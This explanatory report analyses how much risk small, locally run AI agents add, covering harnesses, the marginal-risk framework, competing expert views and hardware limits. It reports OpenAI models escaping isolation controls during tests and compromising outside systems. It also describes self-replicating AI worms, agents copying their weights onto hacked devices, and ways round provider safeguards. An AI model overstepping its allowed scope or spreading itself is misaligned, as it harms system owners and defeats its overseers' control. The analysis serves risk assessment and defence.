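# How much harm small, locally run AI agents can add, and what limits them

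## What a local agent is and how marginal risk is measured

A local AI agent is a language model with software tools that runs on hardware no AI company controls, such as a laptop, a rented server or a hijacked device. A language model reads text and produces more of it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers in a file that store what it learned in training. Most people use language models through a provider, a company that runs the model and can log requests, refuse them, or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model without a provider.

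Whether someone can run a model at home depends largely on its size. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are usually available only through their providers. Small models have up to about 40 billion parameters, few enough to fit on one high-end consumer graphics card after quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits with some loss of quality. There is no official cutoff, and *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, sets it at 30 billion.

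Researchers define marginal risk as the expected harm with a technology minus the expected harm without it, given existing tools and defences. Counting all the harm people do with local agents would overstate what the agents add, because criminals and spies broke into computers long before these agents existed and would continue without them.

### A model in a loop

On its own, a model only turns text into text. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, passes back results and keeps its notes. Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, Claude Code, likewise describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it (cited in *What makes a harness a harness*, 2026).

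Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website is down. The harness, which is ordinary software, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a short piece of text that names a tool and an input for it, such as a request to open the server's error log. The harness opens the log and adds its contents to the text, which the model then reads to produce the next action. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, treat this cycle of prompt, action and observation as the most basic form of agent. The model keeps nothing between rounds, so the harness has to resend everything relevant each time. All of that must fit in the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

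A harness is fairly easy to write. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and ways to add extensions. The smallest harness covers all seven in roughly 100 lines. Its developers report results on a standard software-repair test in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the tests used different models and were run at different dates. The person who runs a local agent decides what goes into the safety and permissions part.

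The harness also affects how well a given model performs, sometimes greatly. Gertler and colleagues collect several comparisons. In the most striking, one model solved 1 of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in one harness and 6 in another, though these counts are small. Stronger evidence comes from a set of 169 software-repair tasks, where one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model.

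Tests of an agent measure the model and its harness together, which matters a good deal for small models. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) list the ways in which models that fit on a single graphics processor fail at break-ins: they repeat an approach that has already failed, they write code with syntax errors, and a password they found early on drops out of the context window before they need it. They hypothesize that such models mostly lack knowledge but can choose sensible next steps well enough, and that a harness can supply the missing knowledge as text. If they are right, a small model's poor score in a bare harness may understate what it can do in a better one.

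### Where the model runs

People use "local" loosely, and three arrangements hide under the word.

In the simplest setup, the attacker runs the model on hardware they own or rent, and no provider reads the requests. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of an open-weight model does not by default see how it is used, whether it runs on a personal computer, a general cloud service or a service that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host knows which model it is running and could work with the developer to watch for misuse. Under the definition above, such a host is a provider if it can log and refuse requests, but a company that only rents out a server is not, even if it can shut the server down.

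An attacker can also run the model on a victim's machine. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and released it in a sealed test network. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed a copy of the model there. Weaker devices it had taken over sent their queries to those machines. The model is remote from the weaker devices, but this still counts as a local agent because no provider can block its use. The victims also pay for the computing, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) likewise had agents install a model's weights and a harness on test machines they had broken into.

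The third arrangement keeps only the harness local and sends the prompts to someone else's model. At least two of the five malware families with AI features in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) worked this way. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used one of them, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL prompted an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters, hosted on the platform Hugging Face, to write commands for gathering documents, then ran the commands without checking them. It sent the results to the attackers and never back to the model, so it did not complete the loop described above. The other, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite PROMPTFLUX's own code, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

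PROMPTSTEAL shows that using a small, open model does not make an agent local. The model's weights would have fitted on the attackers' own graphics card, but the malware called a hosted copy, so a company could log the requests and cut off the attackers' access. QUIETVAULT, a password stealer in the same Google survey, is harder to classify because it used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, and whether the model runs locally depends on the tool.

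### Who sets the goal

An agent may go after a target that a person gave it, or one that nobody gave it. The damage can look the same, but estimating it requires different evidence for each.

Most of the literature deals with the directed case, in which an agent can still act without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes agents in its glossary as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". The Toronto worm is an extreme example. Its makers designed it to spread, but nobody chose its targets or methods once it was running. A criminal who launched a worm like this would be misusing a tool.

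An agent acts on its own initiative when it does things outside what its operator asked for or allowed. Gertler and colleagues report that in July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and some systems belonging to third parties. These were a frontier developer's models, run without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI later built a test of this behaviour and found that the tendency to attack systems outside the assigned scope could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions of a finished product. This is only one test, but it suggests that the harness affects behaviour as well as skill, and the operator of a local agent doesn't have to use a careful one. The extreme case is what the *International AI Safety Report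 2026* calls loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The main frameworks for marginal risk leave out this second kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues consider only intentional misuse and set AI takeover aside as speculative. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI with the model developer Z.AI, omits loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The measurements below therefore apply mainly to agents that people direct.

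### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

The idea of marginal risk grew out of an argument about whether companies should publish model weights. Some researchers had shown that open models could produce phishing emails or facts about dangerous pathogens. Others answered that phishing was already routine and the facts were on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief that urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or older technology.

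Kapoor and colleagues turned that advice into a six-step procedure in February 2024. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The group checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't establish an added risk by itself.

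They also applied the procedure to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because the models ran on a phone, users could tailor them to a specific person, and there were already real victims. The models were equally open in both cases, but the baseline and the room for defence differed. The low rating dates from early 2024, when the group knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with an open model. Guan and colleagues have since shown that an open model on a single graphics processor can find and exploit flaws by itself, though only in a laboratory.

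The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the approach in a July 2024 report. In NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for large models with published weights than for large models without them, greater than for other technology, including smaller models, and greater for future releases than for weights already released. NTIA gave models below 10 billion parameters as an example of other technology. This definition suited its purpose, which was to decide whether to restrict large releases, and in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* it advised against restrictions. But the definition also means that NTIA counted the harm a very small local agent can do as part of the baseline. NTIA also warned that even when marginal risk is low, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

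OpenAI also applied this idea before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, comparing them with three Chinese open-weight models and with closed ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave this "differential harm" more weight than in earlier releases because it could not intervene after publication. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed basing the amount of testing on how far a release is from the best closed models, with lighter checks for releases well below them. Most small models would get the lighter checks.

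The concept of marginal risk is widely accepted, but methods for measuring it are much less developed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, and that many evaluators don't state what sort of attacker they assume. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

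### The arithmetic, with an invented example

A very simple model is enough to show why the baseline matters so much:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

marginal risk = expected harm with the local agent − expected harm under the baseline

The analyst has to state the baseline, which is what the same attacker could do without the agent, and estimate the harm in both cases after defenders have had a chance to respond.

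The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker runs a scripted tool against 10,000 machines and breaks into 50 of them. A local agent, which can run the same script as one of its tools, breaks into those 50 and a further 0.1% of the 10,000, or 10 machines. A frontier model succeeds in 1% of its attempts on the machines the script missed, but the provider closes the attacker's account after 500 attempts, so it adds only 5. The example assumes for now that every break-in does the same harm. The last row of the table adds an older local model that already reaches 8 of the agent's 10 extra machines.

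| What the attacker would otherwise use | Machines entered without the new agent | Machines entered with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| The script | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| The script and the frontier model | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| The script and an older local model | 58 | 60 | 2 |

The agent is the same in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from 2 to 60. A laboratory demonstration without a comparison tool can only provide the figure in the first row. In the third row, the attacker replaces the frontier account with the local agent. If the attacker kept both and they entered different machines, the total would be 65, a gain of 10.

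The third row's result is also fragile, because it depends much more on how quickly the provider closes the account and how easily the attacker gets another than on how capable either model is. The frontier model would match the agent's 10 extra machines if the account survived 1,000 attempts instead of 500, and it would enter about 100 if the account were never closed. The frontier baseline also reflects actual practice. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of generative models as industrial in scale.

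The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. A skilled team might break into the 10 extra machines by hand, so the agent would save them time but add few break-ins. For a beginner, who may not even have the script, the first row is roughly right. This is why Zhang wants evaluators to specify the assumed attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

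All three terms in the formula can vary. The number of attempts depends on how fast the attacker's hardware runs the model. The success rate depends on how much effort the attacker puts in. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei reports that about $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on a set of hacking-competition puzzles by over 40%. The same proportional gain would raise the total in the example from 10 machines to 14. It is doubtful that this gain would carry over to a live network. Earlier actions have lasting effects there, and Wei also found that the possible gain varies a lot between settings with and without such effects.

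Harm per success may be the term that matters most, and it is the one we learn least about from technical tests. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack to one valuable target, at great expense, and hitting many targets with a fixed method. An agent might do both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a scripted break-in costs its victim $1,000 and a tailored one costs $10,000. The script's 50 break-ins do $50,000 of damage and the agent's 10 additional ones add $100,000, so break-ins rise by a fifth and harm triples.

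Defenders can lower the marginal risk by running the same model on their own machines. If they close 15 of the script's 50 ways in and 4 of the 10 the agent adds, the attacker with the agent enters 41 machines. That is nine fewer than the script alone entered before the repairs, so the marginal risk is negative. This example favours the defenders and assumes that they finish the repairs before the attack.

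Comparing each model only with its predecessor, as in the last row of the table, hides the build-up of small increases in risk. If five successive models each let the attacker into 2 more machines than the one before, each increase looks negligible, but together they add 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this build-up, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. An estimate of marginal risk therefore also needs a second baseline, fixed at a stated date.

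## Three views of how much risk local agents add

People who estimate the risk from local agents tend to focus on different factors. Sceptics point to the agents' low success rate and to how much attackers can already do without them. Others reply that a low success rate hardly matters when an attempt costs almost nothing and no company can stop it. Researchers at Anthropic and at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, expect the success rate to rise soon. The last two views are compatible, and several specialists who have spoken on the subject agree with parts of more than one view.

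### Local agents add little

The sceptical view, that small local agents add little risk, rests on four premises. Small models reason badly. Few of the machines an attacker might break into can run one. Ordinary malware already spreads and steals without AI. An attacker skilled enough to use an agent well would pick a better model. If all four hold, a small local agent rarely succeeds, has few places to run, and mostly helps people who already have better tools.

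The case combines objections that specialists made to particular demonstrations, and not all of them would accept its conclusion. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told the news agency AFP in October 2026, in remarks carried by The Herald, that the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their hacking, rather than AI systems going rogue. This supports only part of the case, because it concerns who directs the agent, and a person can direct a small local model as easily as a large hosted one. He was also not surprised that small models might soon spread by themselves, and noted that thermostats and home cameras have historically had very weak security.

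The premise of poor reasoning is the best supported of the four. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model of 8 billion parameters attacked a practice machine full of well-known holes and completed 10.9% of its tasks. The researchers did not run their harness without the model, and they concede that a fixed script working down the harness's ranked list would plausibly have managed the same break-ins, in which case the model added nothing. Test targets also tend to be easier to break into than real ones. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, likened many such test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less scary in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

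PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that the security company ESET found in 2025, illustrates the hardware problem. It used an open-weight model of about 20 billion parameters to write its attack scripts, so it needed access to a program running that model. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock*, typical computers lack the resources to run that program, so the victim's own machine probably couldn't host it. ESET suspected that the malware might instead connect through the victim's local network to a model server elsewhere, but this would work only if the network was poorly divided or allowed such outbound traffic. ESET had not seen PromptLock used in a real attack, and the prototype later turned out to be an academic proof of concept.

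Moving a model onto new machines is also easy to notice. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School points out that the agent in Palisade's study had to copy a weight file of about 119 gigabytes. This objection is weaker for small models, since a 9-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4.5 gigabytes.

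The premise about ordinary malware is that viruses have copied themselves for decades and are limited instead by being fragile and narrow. They are fragile because defenders can close the hole a virus relies on, and narrow because a program written to encrypt files cannot switch to another kind of attack. An AI agent that copies itself adds risk only if it is less fragile or less narrow, and a demonstration of copying alone doesn't test either.

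Attackers also already do a lot of harm without local AI agents. In 2016 the people behind Mirai, a botnet of home routers and cameras, caused an outage that took Amazon, PayPal and Reddit offline for many users, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* Kimwolf, a more recent botnet made up mostly of cheap Android TV boxes, included over two million devices at its peak. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that self-replicating agents are probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

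Attackers can also download better models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled leading US models when it came out in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that its successor, GLM 5.3, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with $1,000 to spend has little reason to use a weaker model that fits on one graphics card.

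This argument also has an economic version. Hosting a large model is difficult and expensive, and anyone who tries to profit from a small one competes with governments and companies that run the best models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have been remarkable in 2011, but a business built on it today would lose its customers to competitors with current models. Hijacking other people's computers reduces the expense, but an attacker who runs a model on them gives up other uses, such as the floods of traffic that Mirai's owners launched.

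The premise about better models also gives us reason to worry less about small models, but not about local agents in general. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so an attacker who runs it on a rented server has a local agent too.

Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech and co-wrote a well-known paper on Mirai, agrees with the sceptics that AI agents will not do anything new. But he expects them to change the economics between attackers and defenders. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, and supporting each new chip design took human work. A model might do that work instead, though Bailey thinks Anthropic has not yet shown this convincingly.

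### Weak agents add risk because attempts are cheap

You and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their own poor result. A success rate of one in ten would disqualify a person paid by the hour, they write, but not a process that costs almost nothing to repeat. The reasoning is a break-even calculation:

an attempt pays if success rate × gain per success > cost per attempt

Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in earns the attacker $1,000 and succeeds one time in ten. The average attempt brings in $100, so a person whose time costs $200 per attempt loses money. An agent that uses ten cents of electricity per attempt would break even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded.

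Repeating an attack on the same machine helps only if failure is partly due to luck. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give the attacker a 65% chance of getting in. But the Virginia agent succeeded on the same two services in all three runs and failed on all the others, so more attempts on that machine would probably have helped little. Being able to make many attempts mainly lets an attacker try more machines, some of which will have a vulnerability the agent can exploit.

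A scripted scanner does that as well, so the harm an agent adds has to be measured against what scripts already do. You and colleagues expect small businesses, schools, local governments and nonprofits to suffer most, because they are the least likely to have monitoring that would catch a clumsy agent. Scripts can presumably break into those organisations easily too, so the total harm there could be large even if agents add little to it. Agents would add something more distinctive after the break-in. A remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, normally leaves a person to decide what is worth taking. You and colleagues suggest that an agent could make that choice itself. They did not test this, but it would raise the harm from each break-in even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

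The other half of the case is that no provider stands between the attacker and the model. The researchers behind the Toronto worm write on their group's website, CleverHans, that refusals, content filters and rate limits are "structurally irrelevant" to an agent that needs only a local graphics card. Developers also train safeguards into models, but NIST, the US standards agency, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

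Without a provider, only hardware and the attacker's patience limit the number of attempts, and the Toronto worm ran on its victims' hardware. Guan and colleagues, who built the worm, answer the comparison with ordinary viruses by contrasting their worm with older ones such as WannaCry. Those exploited predetermined flaws, so defenders could halt them by patching. An agent that chooses an attack to suit each machine has no single flaw to patch. This is a good answer if the agent can also adapt its attacks outside a laboratory.

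Puri extends the argument from companies to governments. Much AI policy uses computing power as a stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations in training, and US export controls restrict the most powerful chips. Neither measure covers small models or the consumer hardware they run on. Puri argues that lowering the limits would not help, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures takes more computing than any of the malicious campaigns in the paper's simulations. A limit low enough to stop those campaigns would also block legitimate research. Most of Puri's cases involve deceiving people, with methods such as fake posts or cloned voices, so they provide little evidence about break-ins. Puri also grants that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out such campaigns.

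The break-even formula leaves out the risk that failed attempts will alert defenders. You et al. found that their agent's dead ends, repeated commands and badly chosen tools showed up clearly in its activity logs and were easy to detect. On a well-monitored network, an agent that fails nine times out of ten gives defenders nine warnings in every ten attempts.

### The risk is small now but the limits are expiring

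In the Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They do not think any small model can do this yet. They report that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. The much larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small self-replicating models may be possible soon after.

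Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the models that can currently replicate reliably do not fit on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change as models shrink and household devices gain computing power.

The date depends heavily on the rate of improvement. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as a 30-billion-parameter model. Puri found that the model size needed to reach a given score on a set of general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that pace, a 25-fold reduction would take about 17 months, so a 30-billion-parameter model would match GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in late 2027. This estimate is crude, because Puri's tests measure skills such as mathematics and following instructions, not hacking, and because a model somewhat smaller than GLM-5.2 might be enough.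 Still, it suggests that the forecast could easily be off by a year. Canal told Engadget that he would have expected the time to be really worried to come around the summer of 2027, but added that Anthropic may well know more than he does.

Palisade's argument also rests on how quickly models are improving. In the study by Air and colleagues, the success rate of Anthropic's frontier models at breaking into a machine and setting up a working model there rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% to 33%. Attackers cannot download these models, so their progress matters for local agents only if downloadable models catch up. Large downloadable models have done so quickly. NIST rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It is much less certain how long small models take to catch up.

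This group worries about even a slow and clumsy replicator because nobody could switch it off. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the Toronto worm's overall success rate at about 37% in *Import AI 467*, which he found concerning but poor. He thinks agents of this kind might end up running on other people's infrastructure, beyond human control.

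Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double in number. It could still grow from one device to the two million that Kimwolf held. That would take 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days per doubling if nobody removed any copies, and defenders would have that time to respond.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He also saw some "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing soon after publishing the report. Canal thinks Anthropic was more likely motivated by fear that competitors will be reckless, but the motive doesn't determine whether the forecast is right.

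A more serious objection is that defences are improving too. A small model that matches today's best in 2027 will face the defences of 2027, which may include much stronger models. This matters much more for a company with a security team than for a TV box that never receives an update, which any model above a fixed level of skill can break into. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic's researchers chose such devices because they are typically poorly secured. But Kimwolf's owners took control of two million devices, mostly of this kind, without a self-replicating model. The added risk there comes mainly from whatever an agent can do that Kimwolf could not, such as working out unfamiliar devices by itself or surviving without central control.

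Even if a model can copy itself, the risk also depends on whether someone releases it to do so or it starts without being told to. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own is still unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could measure:

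- How many machines within an attacker's reach can run a useful model? The objection from PromptLock has most force if every victim needs a model of its own. But the Toronto worm's weaker machines shared a model, and Anthropic's researchers split a single one across 15 TV boxes. The share of capable machines could therefore be low without stopping an agent, as long as the shared arrangement is fast enough to be useful.
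- Does a local agent still depend on outside services? It might fetch its weights from a public website. It might also use stolen credentials to reach a commercial model, a variant that Anthropic's researchers discuss in TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Every such dependence gives some company a chance to cut the agent off.
- How often does a small model get in where a script would fail? You and colleagues intend to make their missing comparison, the harness without the model, their next experiment.
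- Will defenders notice? Anthropic's researchers accept that a worm has to trade speed against stealth, because sending gigabytes to each new device leaves a visible trace. A company may spot that traffic, but in most homes nobody is looking.
- Can an agent keep spreading in a real network? Bailey doubts that the TV box design is a true worm. He expects most infected devices to hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, so the spread would depend on keeping those connections alive.
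- Does cheaper deception produce more victims? Puri argues that a campaign of modest size can do serious damage. If fraudsters are short of ways to collect the money rather than of convincing messages, a model that writes more messages adds little.
- How far behind will small models stay, and who would settle for one? A gang that can rent servers for GLM 5.3 gains little from a model of 9 billion parameters. A beginner might gain more, and so might an attacker who wants to leave no record with a hosting company.

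## What hardware and storage allow

A machine can run an agent only if the model fits in its memory, and the agent's speed depends mostly on how quickly the machine can read that memory. A few multiplications give a rough estimate of both limits, which are much tighter on a television box than on a gaming PC.

### Fitting the model into memory

The space the weights take up is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

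At 4 bits per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes (GB) and one of 27 billion takes up 13.5 GB. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Quantized to 4 bits, it would take up 372 GB, still more than eleven of the largest consumer graphics cards can hold together. But the graphics processor in an Apple computer can use all of the machine's ordinary memory, up to 512 GB (Javat and Kazakov, 2026, *Silicon Showdown*). A well-funded attacker could therefore keep a very large model at home on one computer.

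Storing each weight in 4 bits is the usual compromise between a model's size and its quality. *GreenBench* (2026), a study of power use on Apple machines, tested only a 4-bit format because most people who run models at home use it. *BaseRT* (2026) found that at 8 bits, models of 20 billion parameters and more no longer fitted on an Apple computer with 24 GB of memory. Going below 4 bits saves more space but can severely impair an agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes a very large model that lost the ability to call tools at 2 bits and regained it at 4.

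The model also needs working memory for its context. For every token in the context it keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of its layers. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this store, the key-value cache, at 16 bits per number:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units within the layer) of 128 numbers each, so every token takes up about 131 kilobytes in the key-value cache. A context of 4,096 tokens takes up 0.54 GB, and one of 131,072 tokens takes up 17.2 GB, over four times as much as the model's 4-bit weights. On a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, the weights leave room for at most about 30,000 tokens. Storing the cache in fewer bits makes room for more tokens. The limit matters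 for agents because the harness keeps adding tool results to the context.

### The ceiling on speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the machine has to read every weight the model uses. The processor can usually do the arithmetic faster than the weights arrive from memory. That puts a ceiling on the speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is how much data the machine can read from memory each second. The table shows the formula's results for 4-bit models, using bandwidths from Patel and Singh for a phone and from Javat and Kazakov for the other machines.

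| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for 8 billion parameters | Ceiling for 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | under 10 GB, shared | 77 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Fanless Apple laptop (M2 chip) | 16 GB, shared | 102 GB/s | 26 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s, if almost nothing else is running |
| Laptop with a small Nvidia graphics chip | 6 GB | 192 GB/s | 48 tokens/s | does not fit |
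| Apple computer with an M4 Pro chip | 64 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | 68 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 252 tokens/s | 75 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 448 tokens/s | 133 tokens/s |

A high-end graphics card is thus about ten times as fast as a thin laptop, as long as the model fits on both.

Real speeds are lower than the formula gives. In *llmfit benchmarks*, a collection of results hosted on Hugging Face, a 27-billion-parameter model at about 4 bits generated 28.5 tokens a second on an AMD card with 24 GB. Part of the shortfall comes from overhead that doesn't shrink with the weights. By the formula, going from 8 bits to 4 should nearly double the speed, but *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports gains of 64% on an Apple M2 Pro, 38% on an RTX 4090 and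 20% on a large Apple desktop chip.

A model runs much more slowly when it is slightly too big for the graphics card's memory. Javat and Kazakov ran a 70-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. Compressed to about 3 bits per weight, it fitted on the card and generated 46.5 tokens a second. At 4 bits, a quarter of it had to be kept in the computer's ordinary memory, and the speed fell to 2.3 tokens a second.

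Mixture-of-experts models get around the speed ceiling by using only part of their weights for each token. Most of their weights are divided into groups, called experts, and only a few of these are used each time. On the M4 Pro, one such model with 80 billion parameters, which uses 3 billion per token, generated 52.3 tokens a second, compared with 5.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token.

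This design saves time but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Patel and Singh conclude that no mixture-of-experts model is yet practical on a phone with 8 GB of memory. A machine can leave the experts on disk and fetch them as needed. The model that Willison describes kept 5.5 GB in memory and 209 GB on disk, and generated 4.36 tokens a second. It also used 4 experts per token instead of the usual 10, and Willison could not tell how much this reduced quality. Still, an attacker who accepts slow output can run a model far too big for the machine's memory.

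When a model reads a prompt, the machine handles many tokens at once, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. *metalSPARSE* (2026) puts the peak of a basic M2 chip at 2.86 trillion operations a second, so an 8-billion-parameter model on that chip could read at most about 180 tokens a second. At that rate, a log file of 10,000 tokens would take nearly a minute. An agent that reads long files and writes short commands may spend more time reading than writing, even if the harness saves the cache so that the model needn't reread old text.

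Newer chips speed up reading the prompt much more than writing the answer. A model on Apple's M5 chip starts its answer up to four times as fast as on the M4 but then writes only 19–27% faster, which is roughly the gain in memory bandwidth. Owners can also combine machines. *Import AI 432* describes a test by Exo Labs in which an Nvidia machine read the prompt and an Apple desktop wrote the answer. The pair finished 2.8 times as fast as the Apple machine alone.

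### From tokens to hours

Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens at each step, including its reasoning, and needs 100 steps for a job. Anthropic's researchers got 0.39 tokens a second from 15 linked TV boxes. At that speed, one step takes about 85 minutes and the job about six days. The AMD card, at 28.5 tokens a second, would finish in just under two hours. The mixture-of-experts model that Javat and Kazakov ran at 151 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 would need 22 minutes.

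At 200,000 tokens, the invented job is about the right size. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's researchers estimated that a 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours to get a copy of itself running on such boxes. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. A 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours. Ordinary malware can start work within seconds if the machine matches the setup it was written for.

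Six days is too long for some jobs, because the owner may change a stolen password or switch off a device in that time. An agent that sorts through stolen documents has no such deadline. Short jobs are also quick on ordinary hardware. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) used the small model that comes with Google's Chrome browser as an agent on a laptop. Each prompt took about 1.4 seconds on the laptop's graphics chip and 3.7 seconds on its main processor, so the maximum of 20 steps would take about 30 to 75 seconds.

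These figures partly support the argument that attempts cost almost nothing. If a graphics card draws 400 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, two hours of work cost 16 cents. But the card can complete only about 12 such jobs a day, so working through 10,000 targets would take more than two years. Running several jobs at once would take much less time, because each time the card reads the weights, it can use them for every job. Each job needs its own cache, though, so the memory left after loading the weights limits how many can run together. A scripted scanner doesn't have to wait for the card, so an attacker with one card would do better to run the script first and save the agent for the machines that look worth the time.

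### Moving and storing the weights

The time to send a model over a network is:

seconds = gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ megabits per second

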